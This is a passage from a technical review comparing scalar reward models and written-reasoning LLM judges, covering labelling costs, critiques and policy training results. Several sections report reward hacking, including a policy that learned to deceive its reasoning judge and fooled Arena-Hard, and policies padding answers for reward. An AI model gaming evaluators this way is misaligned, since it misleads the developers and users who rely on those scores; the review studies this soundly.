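The paper puts the number of human-checked pairs at under 500,000, but the true figure may be much smaller. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or 78,000 to 117,000 in total. That is less than 0.5% of the final dataset. At the quoted prices, these labels would have cost between about $8,000 and $82,000, not counting the authors' unpaid work.

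The resulting scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, 80.0% on JudgeBench and 83.4% on PPE Correctness. J1, the generative judge with 70 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, 60.0% and 72.9%. The comparison shows that a scalar model can benefit from AI labels without writing anything when it scores a rollout. It can't establish which design learns more from a given label, because the two models had very different training data, with J1 learning from only 22,000 synthetic pairs.

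On problems that need long reasoning, a judge that generates reasoning before answering still had an advantage. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not trained as a reward model, scored 86.2% on JudgeBench with high reasoning effort. It scored well above the Skywork model on reasoning and coding, but below it on knowledge questions.

### The human labels that remain

People checked only a small share of the Skywork data, but their work accounted for much of the improvement. In an experiment on the first round of labelling, filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the scalar model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs improved the result by 0.9 points compared with AI labelling without such examples.

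The value of human labels also depended on what annotators could see and use. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. This could be chance, because the sets of pairs in the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators checked them. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw guidelines that a language model had written for each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and code. The most valuable human labels were therefore made with a good deal of AI help.

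Liu, Zeng and colleagues also relabelled their human-checked pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar checked pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

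Language models alone did worst on subjective questions, which are the ones a program can't check. The table probably overstates how well the combined methods work, because the original labels came from people who used AI tools, and the examples came from the same set of pairs as the test. Still, people without tools agreed with the original labels on subjective questions 13 percentage points more often than the language models did.

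These figures measure agreement with trained annotators, not specialists. On difficult mathematics and code, the team found language models more reliable than the annotators, who were not experts in every topic. The team also found that different models had their own strong biases, especially on questions with several acceptable answers or none.

Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, whereas AI labels tend to be consistent but biased. More data reduces the effect of random errors but not of consistent bias. If labellers pick the better of two kinds of answer three times out of four, a reward model trained on many labels can still learn which kind is better. If an AI labeller always prefers the longer answer, extra labels only reinforce that preference in the reward model.

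Adding AI labels to human ones doesn't always help. In one experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a policy trained with both won only 46 to 48% of comparisons against a policy trained with human labels alone. Lambert suggests starting with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually. Some developers send only the hardest cases to people.

A budget for a mixed dataset has three parts:

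total cost = human price × human labels + guided AI price × guided AI labels + automatic price × automatically filtered pairs

In an illustrative budget of $50,000, Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume that a human label costs $0.50, a guided AI label $0.05 and an automatically filtered pair $0.01. They propose 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs, but the first two would use up the whole budget. The budget could instead cover, for example, 40,000 human labels ($20,000), 200,000 guided AI labels ($10,000) and 2 million filtered pairs ($20,000).

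Skywork saved labour partly by avoiding difficult judgements. The annotators prioritised objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The paper acknowledges that the strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. A developer who wants a reward model to handle real disagreement between people would have to pay for more subjective labels, which take longer to collect.

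### What it takes to collect human critiques

AI-written critiques replace much more laborious human work. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected written feedback from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Three to five people rated each answer on a five-step scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful, then explained their rating in 50 to 250 words. They could look up facts online but not use language models. For science and programming questions, Nvidia required relevant qualifications, such as a degree or experience in software engineering.

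For each answer, Nvidia's team kept the three assessments that agreed most, because outliers were usually mistakes. It dropped prompts on which even those three disagreed strongly. The final set covers 81,642 answers and about 245,000 critiques. If each critique took ten minutes, they would represent about 41,000 hours of work. By comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter model to write similar feedback took 640 GPU-hours.

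Payment also affected the quality of the data. Nvidia had other annotators revise some of the answers according to the feedback, and many of the early revisions ignored it. When the researchers examined these disagreements, they found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. The editors had an incentive to overlook faults that would require major changes, and deleting text was easier than writing it. The bad revisions shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Nvidia had to have the bad revisions redone.

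Ye and colleagues found that a small number of human critiques improved a reward model slightly more than critiques from GPT-4 Turbo did. If that holds more widely, a strong model can replace most human critics with a small loss of accuracy. But critiques from a weak model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, made a reward model of the same size less accurate than it was without critiques.

Human critiques can guide a judge's reinforcement learning even when they cover only part of the training data. In one experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a judge trained this way performed about as well as one with human critiques for all its data. The saving depended on HelpSteer3, a dataset whose critiques somebody had already paid for.

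### Critiques that help human reviewers

AI critiques can also make human reviewers more accurate instead of replacing them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on faults in an answer, mostly in computer code. Each comment quotes the part of the answer it refers to, so a reviewer can check it directly.

Training this critic required a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bug was. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and the critic, as in ordinary RLHF. Critics that learned only from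 unaltered code did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues estimate that a critic without this training would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to find as many inserted bugs. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that well-designed human data can substitute for a large amount of compute.

To compare CriticGPT with people, OpenAI had contractors write their own reviews. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, a 50-minute review would cost $25, more than 35 times as much as the most expensive Skywork label. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63% of cases with naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% of cases with inserted bugs. The human reviews were shorter, and the reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular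 software library.

CriticGPT invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who started from its critiques and could edit them found more of the serious problems than reviewers working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone. This improves the review, but a person still has to read the code and check each comment.

Better reviews may also show that old labels need correcting. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem.

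OpenAI did not train a policy on the improved labels because the experiment would have been too expensive. McAleese and colleagues assume that finding more bugs leads to better policies, but warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into human labels.

### Writing and checking criteria

Written criteria save more work the more often a developer can reuse them. Constitutional AI's 16 principles applied to every harmful prompt, so labelling more answers required no more writing. A rubric for one medical question is of little use for another. Clinicians wrote almost ten criteria for each HealthBench conversation, so covering twice as many conversations would take roughly twice the work. A scalar model trained on human preferences can score answers to new prompts without new criteria, although it may score them badly.

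Language models can write the criteria for individual questions, leaving people to check them. Language models wrote the guidelines for Skywork's annotators, and people rated the quality of a sample of 500 at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The guidelines made human labels more useful but did not replace them. People also have to notice when a criterion has unwanted effects, as with the Kimi K2 rules that discouraged the model from admitting uncertainty.

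AI verdicts need similar checks, and the work adds up quickly. If a judge agrees with a proportion p of n human labels, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 labels and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 3.8 percentage points, too wide to detect most differences between judges. Reducing it to one point takes about 7,200 labels, which would cost $720 to $5,040 at Skywork's prices. A developer who wants that precision for each of ten kinds of request needs about 72,000 labels, nearly as many as Skywork's annotators produced in nine months.

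## What happens to the models trained on these rewards

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test a reward model on answers that other models wrote in advance. But training keeps changing the policy's answers to increase the reward. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, perhaps because it is long or sounds confident, the policy tends to produce more of it. A benchmark with fixed answers can't show how vulnerable a reward model is to this kind of reward hacking.

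### Rising rewards and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard because human labels would have cost too much. They trained smaller scalar models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold-standard model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, but the gold-standard score peaked and then fell.

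The curve follows a simple formula. For best-of-N sampling,

gold-standard score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the policy normally writes. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The divergence for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.35 for N = 16, 2.43 for N = 1,000 and 3.16 for N = 60,000. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold-standard scores are 0.99, 1.25 and 1.16. Choosing from 60,000 answers thus gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β ln d in place of βd, and the curve again rises and then falls.

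Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, every extra point of reward brings half a point of quality. Quality rises more slowly than reward but never declines, so an observed decline suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors that the policy can exploit.

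Larger reward models and more preference data both improved gold-standard scores. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point did not help more than stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in the performance of policies trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

A judge that only gives the probability of "Yes" can fail in the same way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics, where the correct answers are known. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed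 at 33%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain.

In one example, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored this solution at 0.82 out of 1. A judge that wrote out the addition might have caught the mistake, but Wang did not test judges that reason before scoring.

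### Training against a gold-standard judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues adapted the design of Gao and colleagues to test reasoning judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these judgements to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO, using this reward:

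reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² / 81

If the gold-standard score was 7, a judge that gave 5 would earn 0.95, and one that gave 0 would earn 0.40. An invalid score earned −1. This second stage mainly improved formatting, cutting the share of malformed judgements from 5–10% to under 1%.

The team used these judges to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The training prompts were new to the judges. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold standard scored each policy's answers to 1,000 other prompts.

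With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. This happened with judges of every size, though larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. The team also trained the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge and four different penalties for moving away from the starting model, but none of them prevented the fall.

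Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges again got nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their gold-standard scores kept rising too. These rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the gold-standard score still fell late in training, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

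Reasoning judges had solved the problem only by the measure the team had chosen. When the researchers read about 100 answers from the strongest policy, the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had learned to consistently deceive the evaluator instead of helping the user. The judges already had instructions to give very low scores to answers crafted to manipulate them. The team tried several stronger warnings, but the gold standard still gave these answers high scores.

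The deception also worked on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table gives style-adjusted scores and includes some leading 2025 models for comparison. The team trained one of the two Llama policies with a pairwise judge, which also reasoned before choosing.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
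| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| OpenAI o4-mini, high effort | 79.8 | 81.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 thus appeared to be about as good as o3. The benchmark used a different evaluator and different prompts from those in training, and a different format for the pointwise policy, so the deception was not specific to one judge. However, OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which may share weaknesses that another company's model does not have. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to the different starting models.

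### Which judges kept the gold-standard score high

Liu, Yu and colleagues then varied the judges to find out why the reasoning ones behaved differently. The table shows agreement in Krippendorff's alpha, as before.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' gold-standard scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
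| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| 4B, high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard was a poor guide to what happened in training. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained on it still hacked the reward. The third and sixth judges had almost equal agreement but opposite results, even though the third was twice as large. This is probably because the agreement test used answers from ordinary models, while a policy late in training writes answers unlike any in the test.

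The high scores required a judge that had learned long reasoning from the gold standard itself. The third judge learned to reason through GRPO from the gold standard's scores alone, and the policies trained on its rewards hacked it much as other policies hacked the non-reasoning judges. An ordinary Qwen3 4B that reasoned but had no training as a judge produced only small gains. The main comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning judges therefore also reflects the extra information in the gold standard's reasoning.

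The result is still the best evidence that written reasoning can keep a judge's standards stable during training. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing kept rewarding what the gold standard rewarded even as the policy's answers changed drastically, while a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did not. If the gold standard had been reliable, a developer would want a reward model to behave like the smaller judge.

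But the small judge seems to have learned the gold standard's weaknesses along with its preferences, and the policy learned to exploit them. This may be worse than ordinary reward hacking. A developer using a non-reasoning judge would see the gold-standard score fall and could go back to an earlier version of the policy. With the reasoning judge, the stronger judge and the public benchmark both gave the policy high scores, and somebody had to read the answers to discover the problem. The sudden improvement late in training was a warning sign, but a developer could easily have mistaken it for progress.

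Written judgements did have the advantage here that a reader can sometimes see why a score is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the gold standard's reasoning accepts the answer's misleading claims without checking them against the user's request. Developers benefit from this only if they read a sample of judgements during training, particularly those that give the highest scores.

The experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer policies trained with reasoning judges, because the gold-standard score stopped measuring quality. It is also unclear how much these policies had really improved before they began to deceive. An earlier version of one might have been better than any policy trained with non-reasoning judges, but nobody asked people to compare them.

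### Latent reasoning traces

A few studies have trained policies with different reward models and compared the results. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best controlled. Its reward model, LatentRM, is a critique-plus-scalar design like CLoud. It reads all the answers to a prompt, then writes criteria and an assessment of each answer. A scalar model reads this text and computes the rewards.

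LatentRM rewards each critique with the logarithm of the probability that the scalar model gives to the labelled ranking after reading it, instead of rewarding the right verdict. Suppose the scalar model gives the labelled ranking a probability of 0.8 after reading one critique and 0.6 after reading another. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.51, and the advantages, which LatentRM doesn't divide by the standard deviation, are about 0.14 and −0.14. Both critiques point to the right answer, but training favours the one that helped the scalar model more.

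The team trained LatentRM and three other reward models from the same base model, Qwen3 4B, on the same 43,000 examples. The other three were an ordinary scalar model, a generative judge and a multitask model. The multitask model had the same two parts as LatentRM, but its writing part was trained on its own written scores. The team then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3 4B for 100 steps of GRPO. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from each of five datasets, with a correction for length.

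| Opponent of the LatentRM policy | LatentRM policy's win rate |
|---|---|
| Policy trained with the scalar model | 58.5% |
| Untrained policy | 56.9% |
| Policy trained with the multitask model | 52.0% |
| Policy trained with the generative judge | 51.5% |

With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the advantages over the scalar model's policy and the untrained policy are probably real, but the other two could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar model's policy had over-optimized its reward, because it did worse against LatentRM's policy than the untrained policy did. But the difference between 58.5% and 56.9% is too small to show that training on the scalar model's reward made the policy worse.

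The team did not directly compare the policy trained with the generative judge against the one trained with the scalar model. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these policies, the win rates imply that the generative judge's policy would win about 57% of the time. This is stronger evidence for written judgement in general than for LatentRM's particular way of training it.

The policy trained with the generative judge was about as good as the one trained with LatentRM, which a developer would not have expected from the benchmarks. On PPE Correctness, LatentRM scored 72.1%, the scalar model 65.8% and the generative judge 64.0%.

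The comparison used the same base model and data for both reward models, but not the same amount of compute. LatentRM could generate up to 8,192 tokens per judgement during its own training, while the scalar model generated none. A larger scalar model trained with the same compute as LatentRM might have performed as well. The team also trained each model only once. The evaluator belongs to the same model family as the policies and reward models, so it may share their preferences.

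### PaTaRM and instructions that a program can check

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a pointwise judge from preference pairs much as IRPM does, but gives the judge a larger reward when it scores the preferred answer more than two points above the other. The judge also writes one to three criteria for each request and adds them to fixed criteria for that type of task.

The fairest test in the paper uses best-of-8 sampling instead of training a policy, with Qwen3 4B or GPT-4o mini generating the answers. It compares PaTaRM with a scalar model that has the same base model, Qwen3 8B, and the same training data. InfoBench, like AlpacaEval, uses automated grading for open-ended answers, while programs check the answers to IFEval.

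| Generator and selection | AlpacaEval | InfoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, random choice | 14.2 | 84.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, scalar model | 14.7 | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, PaTaRM | 20.0 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, random choice | 57.9 | 88.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, scalar model | 59.9 | 89.4 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, PaTaRM | 59.9 | 89.9 | 79.9 |

PaTaRM picked clearly better answers than the scalar model did when choosing among the weaker generator's answers, but the two reward models were nearly equal on the stronger generator's. At 14 billion parameters, PaTaRM also had a small advantage on GPT-4o mini's answers. The scalar model had scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%) but lower on RM-Bench (70.3% to 78.7%).

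Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM, as a reward for policy training, with a scalar model from the Skywork series that was built on a different base model and trained on different data. Policy training lasted 128 steps, with four rollouts for each of 256 prompts per step. The IFEval figures are averages of the benchmark's four measures.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | InfoBench, Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval, Qwen3 14B | InfoBench, Qwen3 14B |
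|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 46.3 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| GRPO with the Skywork model | 46.7 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 87.8 |
| GRPO with PaTaRM | 49.2 | 84.3 | 90.9 | 89.2 |

The IFEval results are valuable because a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, and a policy can't persuade it to accept one that doesn't. PaTaRM led there by 2.5 points with the smaller policy and 1.1 with the larger one. But the Skywork model it was compared with was old and fairly weak, scoring 70.1% on RM-Bench, more than 20 points below Skywork-Reward-V2, its successor of the same size. The policy results therefore can't show that written judgements are better than scores from the best scalar model of the same size.

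In a shorter experiment on mathematics problems, a Qwen3 8B policy trained with PaTaRM solved 95.2% of MATH-500 after 96 steps, compared with 95.0% when trained on a programmed check of the final answer and 93.6% when trained with the Skywork model. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores were 94.3%, 90.6% and 93.7%, in the same order. Surprisingly, the judge beat a correct answer check, possibly because the policy already solved about 90% of these problems. All four rollouts for a problem would then often earn the same reward from the program, which provided no training signal, while the judge's scores could still differ.

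The training time did not match either. A step took 1,230 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM, 25% longer than the 987 seconds with a scalar model of the same size. With 14 billion parameters, PaTaRM took 39% longer. Training with the scalar model could have used that extra time for more steps or more rollouts, which the paper doesn't test.

### A larger scalar model instead

Developers can also use extra compute for a larger scalar model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained scalar models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs, then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Their training recipe takes about 800 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt.

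The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard after correction for style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored much higher without that correction than with it, because it had learned to gain reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. Its policy also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, although code scores differed by less than 1%. The smaller reward models gave noisier rewards, and the team needed extra measures to keep training from collapsing when using them.

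RewardBench scores again did little to predict problems in the trained policy. The smallest reward model scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%, but the team found that a higher score did not always mean a better policy. They suspect that once a reward model scores above 90%, its resistance to reward hacking matters more than further gains on the benchmark.

The study matched the data and the training recipe, but the larger models used more compute. By the earlier estimate, scoring an answer with a 72-billion-parameter scalar model takes 9 times as much arithmetic as with an 8-billion-parameter one. Eight written judgements from an 8-billion-parameter judge take only 6.2 times as much as the small scalar model, so such a judge would be a realistic alternative to the large one, but Nvidia did not include one. The main models in the report did worse on IFEval after this stage of training. The team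 suggests that a large generative reward model might fix this, but leaves testing it to future work.

### How long the training lasted and who judged the results

The policy had far more opportunity to exploit its reward in some of these experiments than in others. The table shows the total number of rollouts, which is the number of steps multiplied by the number of rollouts per step. The total for the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues is correct only if the batch size counts prompts, which seems likely.

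| Study | Policies | Steps | Rollouts scored in a run | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | 1,200 | 9.8 million | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 |
| Wang, Lee and colleagues | AceReason-Nemotron 7B | about 800 | about 820,000 | Arena-Hard's model judge, tests with known answers |
| Jian and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 14B | 128 | 131,000 | Programs, automated grading |
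| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 100 | 51,000 | Qwen3.7-Plus |

In the longest experiment, the gold-standard scores began to rise rapidly only after 700 steps, or about 5.7 million rollouts. The LatentRM run ended after less than 1% as many rollouts. The short experiments show which reward model works better early in training, but a policy that looks best after 100 steps may not be best after 1,000. Nvidia's run was also short by this measure, so its success with a 72-billion-parameter scalar model fits the finding that larger non-reasoning judges delay reward hacking. Rollout counts allow only a rough comparison, because the studies also used different learning rates and prompts.

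None of the four studies reports a blind comparison of its policies by human raters. OpenAI's early work on RLHF and Anthropic's on Constitutional AI used people to compare policies, but those policies learned from scalar reward models, not from judges that write before scoring. The evaluations in the four studies that are hardest to game are scored by programs, as in IFEval and the mathematics tests, but these cover the kinds of request for which developers least need a judge.

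## What evidence a claim of cost-effectiveness needs

A judge is cost-effective if it produces a better policy than any other use of the same budget, or an equally good policy for less money. Nobody has published an experiment that measures this directly. Developers mostly rely on benchmark scores, and comparisons of those scores often fail to separate the effect of writing a critique from the effects of a different base model, more data or more compute.

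### Accuracy on the same base model

Liu, Wang and colleagues ran one of the fairest tests of accuracy when they introduced DeepSeek-GRM. They rebuilt four rival designs on the same base model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and trained each on all the preference data it could use.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
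| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Critique-out-Loud (CLoud) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Pairwise scalar model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM beat the ordinary scalar model by 1.3 points on average with a single judgement, but the scalar model was better on both halves of PPE, by 3.6 points on human preferences and 6.9 on questions with checkable answers. The pairwise judge went through the same two training stages as DeepSeek-GRM and still came last, so writing a critique doesn't guarantee an advantage.

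DeepSeek-GRM's lead over the scalar model depends on one benchmark, RMB. On the other three, the scalar model averages 72.2 and DeepSeek-GRM 70.2. Within RMB, the scalar model was slightly better at picking the more helpful of two answers (83.0% against 80.5%) but much worse at picking the less harmful one (51.0%, about chance, against 76.1%).

That is a serious weakness in a reward model for safety training, but the labels may exaggerate it. To produce the labels in *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write five key features of a good answer to each request, then score the answers against them. DeepSeek-GRM judges in much the same way. Human annotators agreed with the labels on only 78% of a sample of harmlessness pairs, so some of DeepSeek-GRM's lead could come from its similarity to GPT-4 Turbo.

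The DeepSeek paper also reports inconsistent RewardBench scores, which could erase DeepSeek-GRM's lead. Its breakdown by category gives the ordinary scalar model an average of 87.1 and the pairwise scalar model 81.7, but its overall results have the two scores swapped. If the breakdown is right, the ordinary scalar model averages 70.0 over the four benchmarks, just above DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9.

Unlike the scalar models, DeepSeek-GRM was also trained on general instruction examples and a larger model's judgements. A version fine-tuned without the general examples scored only 63.3, and a scalar model might also have benefited from them.

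The score of 72.8 also required far more compute than any of the competing models used. A fairer comparison is with Nemotron-4-340B, an Nvidia scalar model that is 12.6 times the size of DeepSeek-GRM and scored 70.5. DeepSeek-GRM scored 72.0 with eight filtered votes. At the text lengths assumed earlier, these votes and the filter take about 9 to 19 times as much arithmetic as a scalar model of the same size, depending on how much of the input processing the software can reuse. DeepSeek-GRM therefore did better at roughly equal compute, although the two models had different base models and training data.

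### Matching the base but not the data

The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 and the hybrid judge of Wu, Zhang and colleagues were both built on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The hybrid had the higher average score, 84.3 to 83.2, entirely because of RM-Bench, where it scored 87.9 to the scalar model's 82.6. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench (93.7 to 92.0) and JudgeBench (73.4 to 73.0). With 4 billion parameters, the two designs tied at an average of 81.4.

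The scalar model had about a thousand times as much preference data, so the near-tie can't show which design is better on equal data. The hybrid's two modes are a closer comparison, and it scored 6.6 points higher when it reasoned first than when it gave an immediate verdict. Some of that gain may come from the reinforcement learning that only the reasoning mode received. Still, writing out the reasoning seems to help considerably when preference data is scarce, and a scalar model seems able to make up most of the difference with far more data.

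Using the same base model for both designs can still favour one of them. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, which can reason at length, made worse scalar models than the older Qwen2.5. At 14 billion parameters, the Qwen3 version scored 91.7% on RewardBench and the Qwen2.5 version scored 93.2%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters on a harder successor to RewardBench. The version built on Llama 3.1 scored 84.1% and the one built on Qwen3 scored 78.4%. A comparison that builds both designs on Qwen3 may therefore handicap the scalar model, and a developer choosing between them would want each one on the base model that suits it.

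### Whether judges gain more from size

Wang, Wang and colleagues reported in January 2026 that scalar models outperform judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve much less with size. Across seven benchmarks, the best scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8%. Their own judge averaged 63.4% with 7 billion parameters and 73.0% with 32 billion.

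However, most of the judge's improvement with size was already present in its base models. Before any training as judges, the larger model led the smaller by 14.6 points, and training narrowed the gap to 9.6. The scalar models came from different teams and were trained on different data, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Scalar models from a single family, which Wang, Lee and colleagues trained on the same data, did improve with size.

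The January results suggest that a large judge can be a good use of compute for choosing between two answers. At the lengths assumed earlier, one comparison by the 32-billion-parameter judge takes about half the arithmetic of scoring both answers with the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. The advantage disappears if the judge must compare every pair in a group of eight rollouts, because that takes 28 comparisons, while the scalar model needs only eight scores.

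### Whether accuracy predicts the policy

These comparisons matter for training only if a more accurate reward model gives a better policy, and researchers test this by correlating the two. Spearman's rank correlation, for example, is 1 if the benchmark puts the reward models in the same order as the policies they produce, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For n reward models without ties, it is

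ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If a benchmark ranks four reward models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the policies trained with them rank 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks is a fairly good guide to how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. Zhou and colleagues had scalar models pick the best of five answers and found that the quality of the chosen answers correlated positively with the models' RMB scores but poorly with their RewardBench scores. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark also picked better solutions to programming and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and best-of-N performance across 113 reward models. Best-of-N sampling is similar to these benchmarks because in both the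 reward model ranks a few answers that it did not help shape.

The link is weaker for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, the results hardly differed among reward models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2. They concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. Wang, Lee and colleagues likewise found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

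Comparing only top models weakens a correlation for a purely statistical reason. If the correlation over all reward models is r, and the benchmark scores of the top models are only u times as spread out as those of the full set, the expected correlation among the top models is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 1/3, this is 0.41. A benchmark that reliably separates good reward models from bad ones can therefore be a poor guide to choosing between two good ones, which is the choice a developer usually faces. The narrower range alone wouldn't make the correlation negative, which would have to result from chance or a fault that high scorers share.

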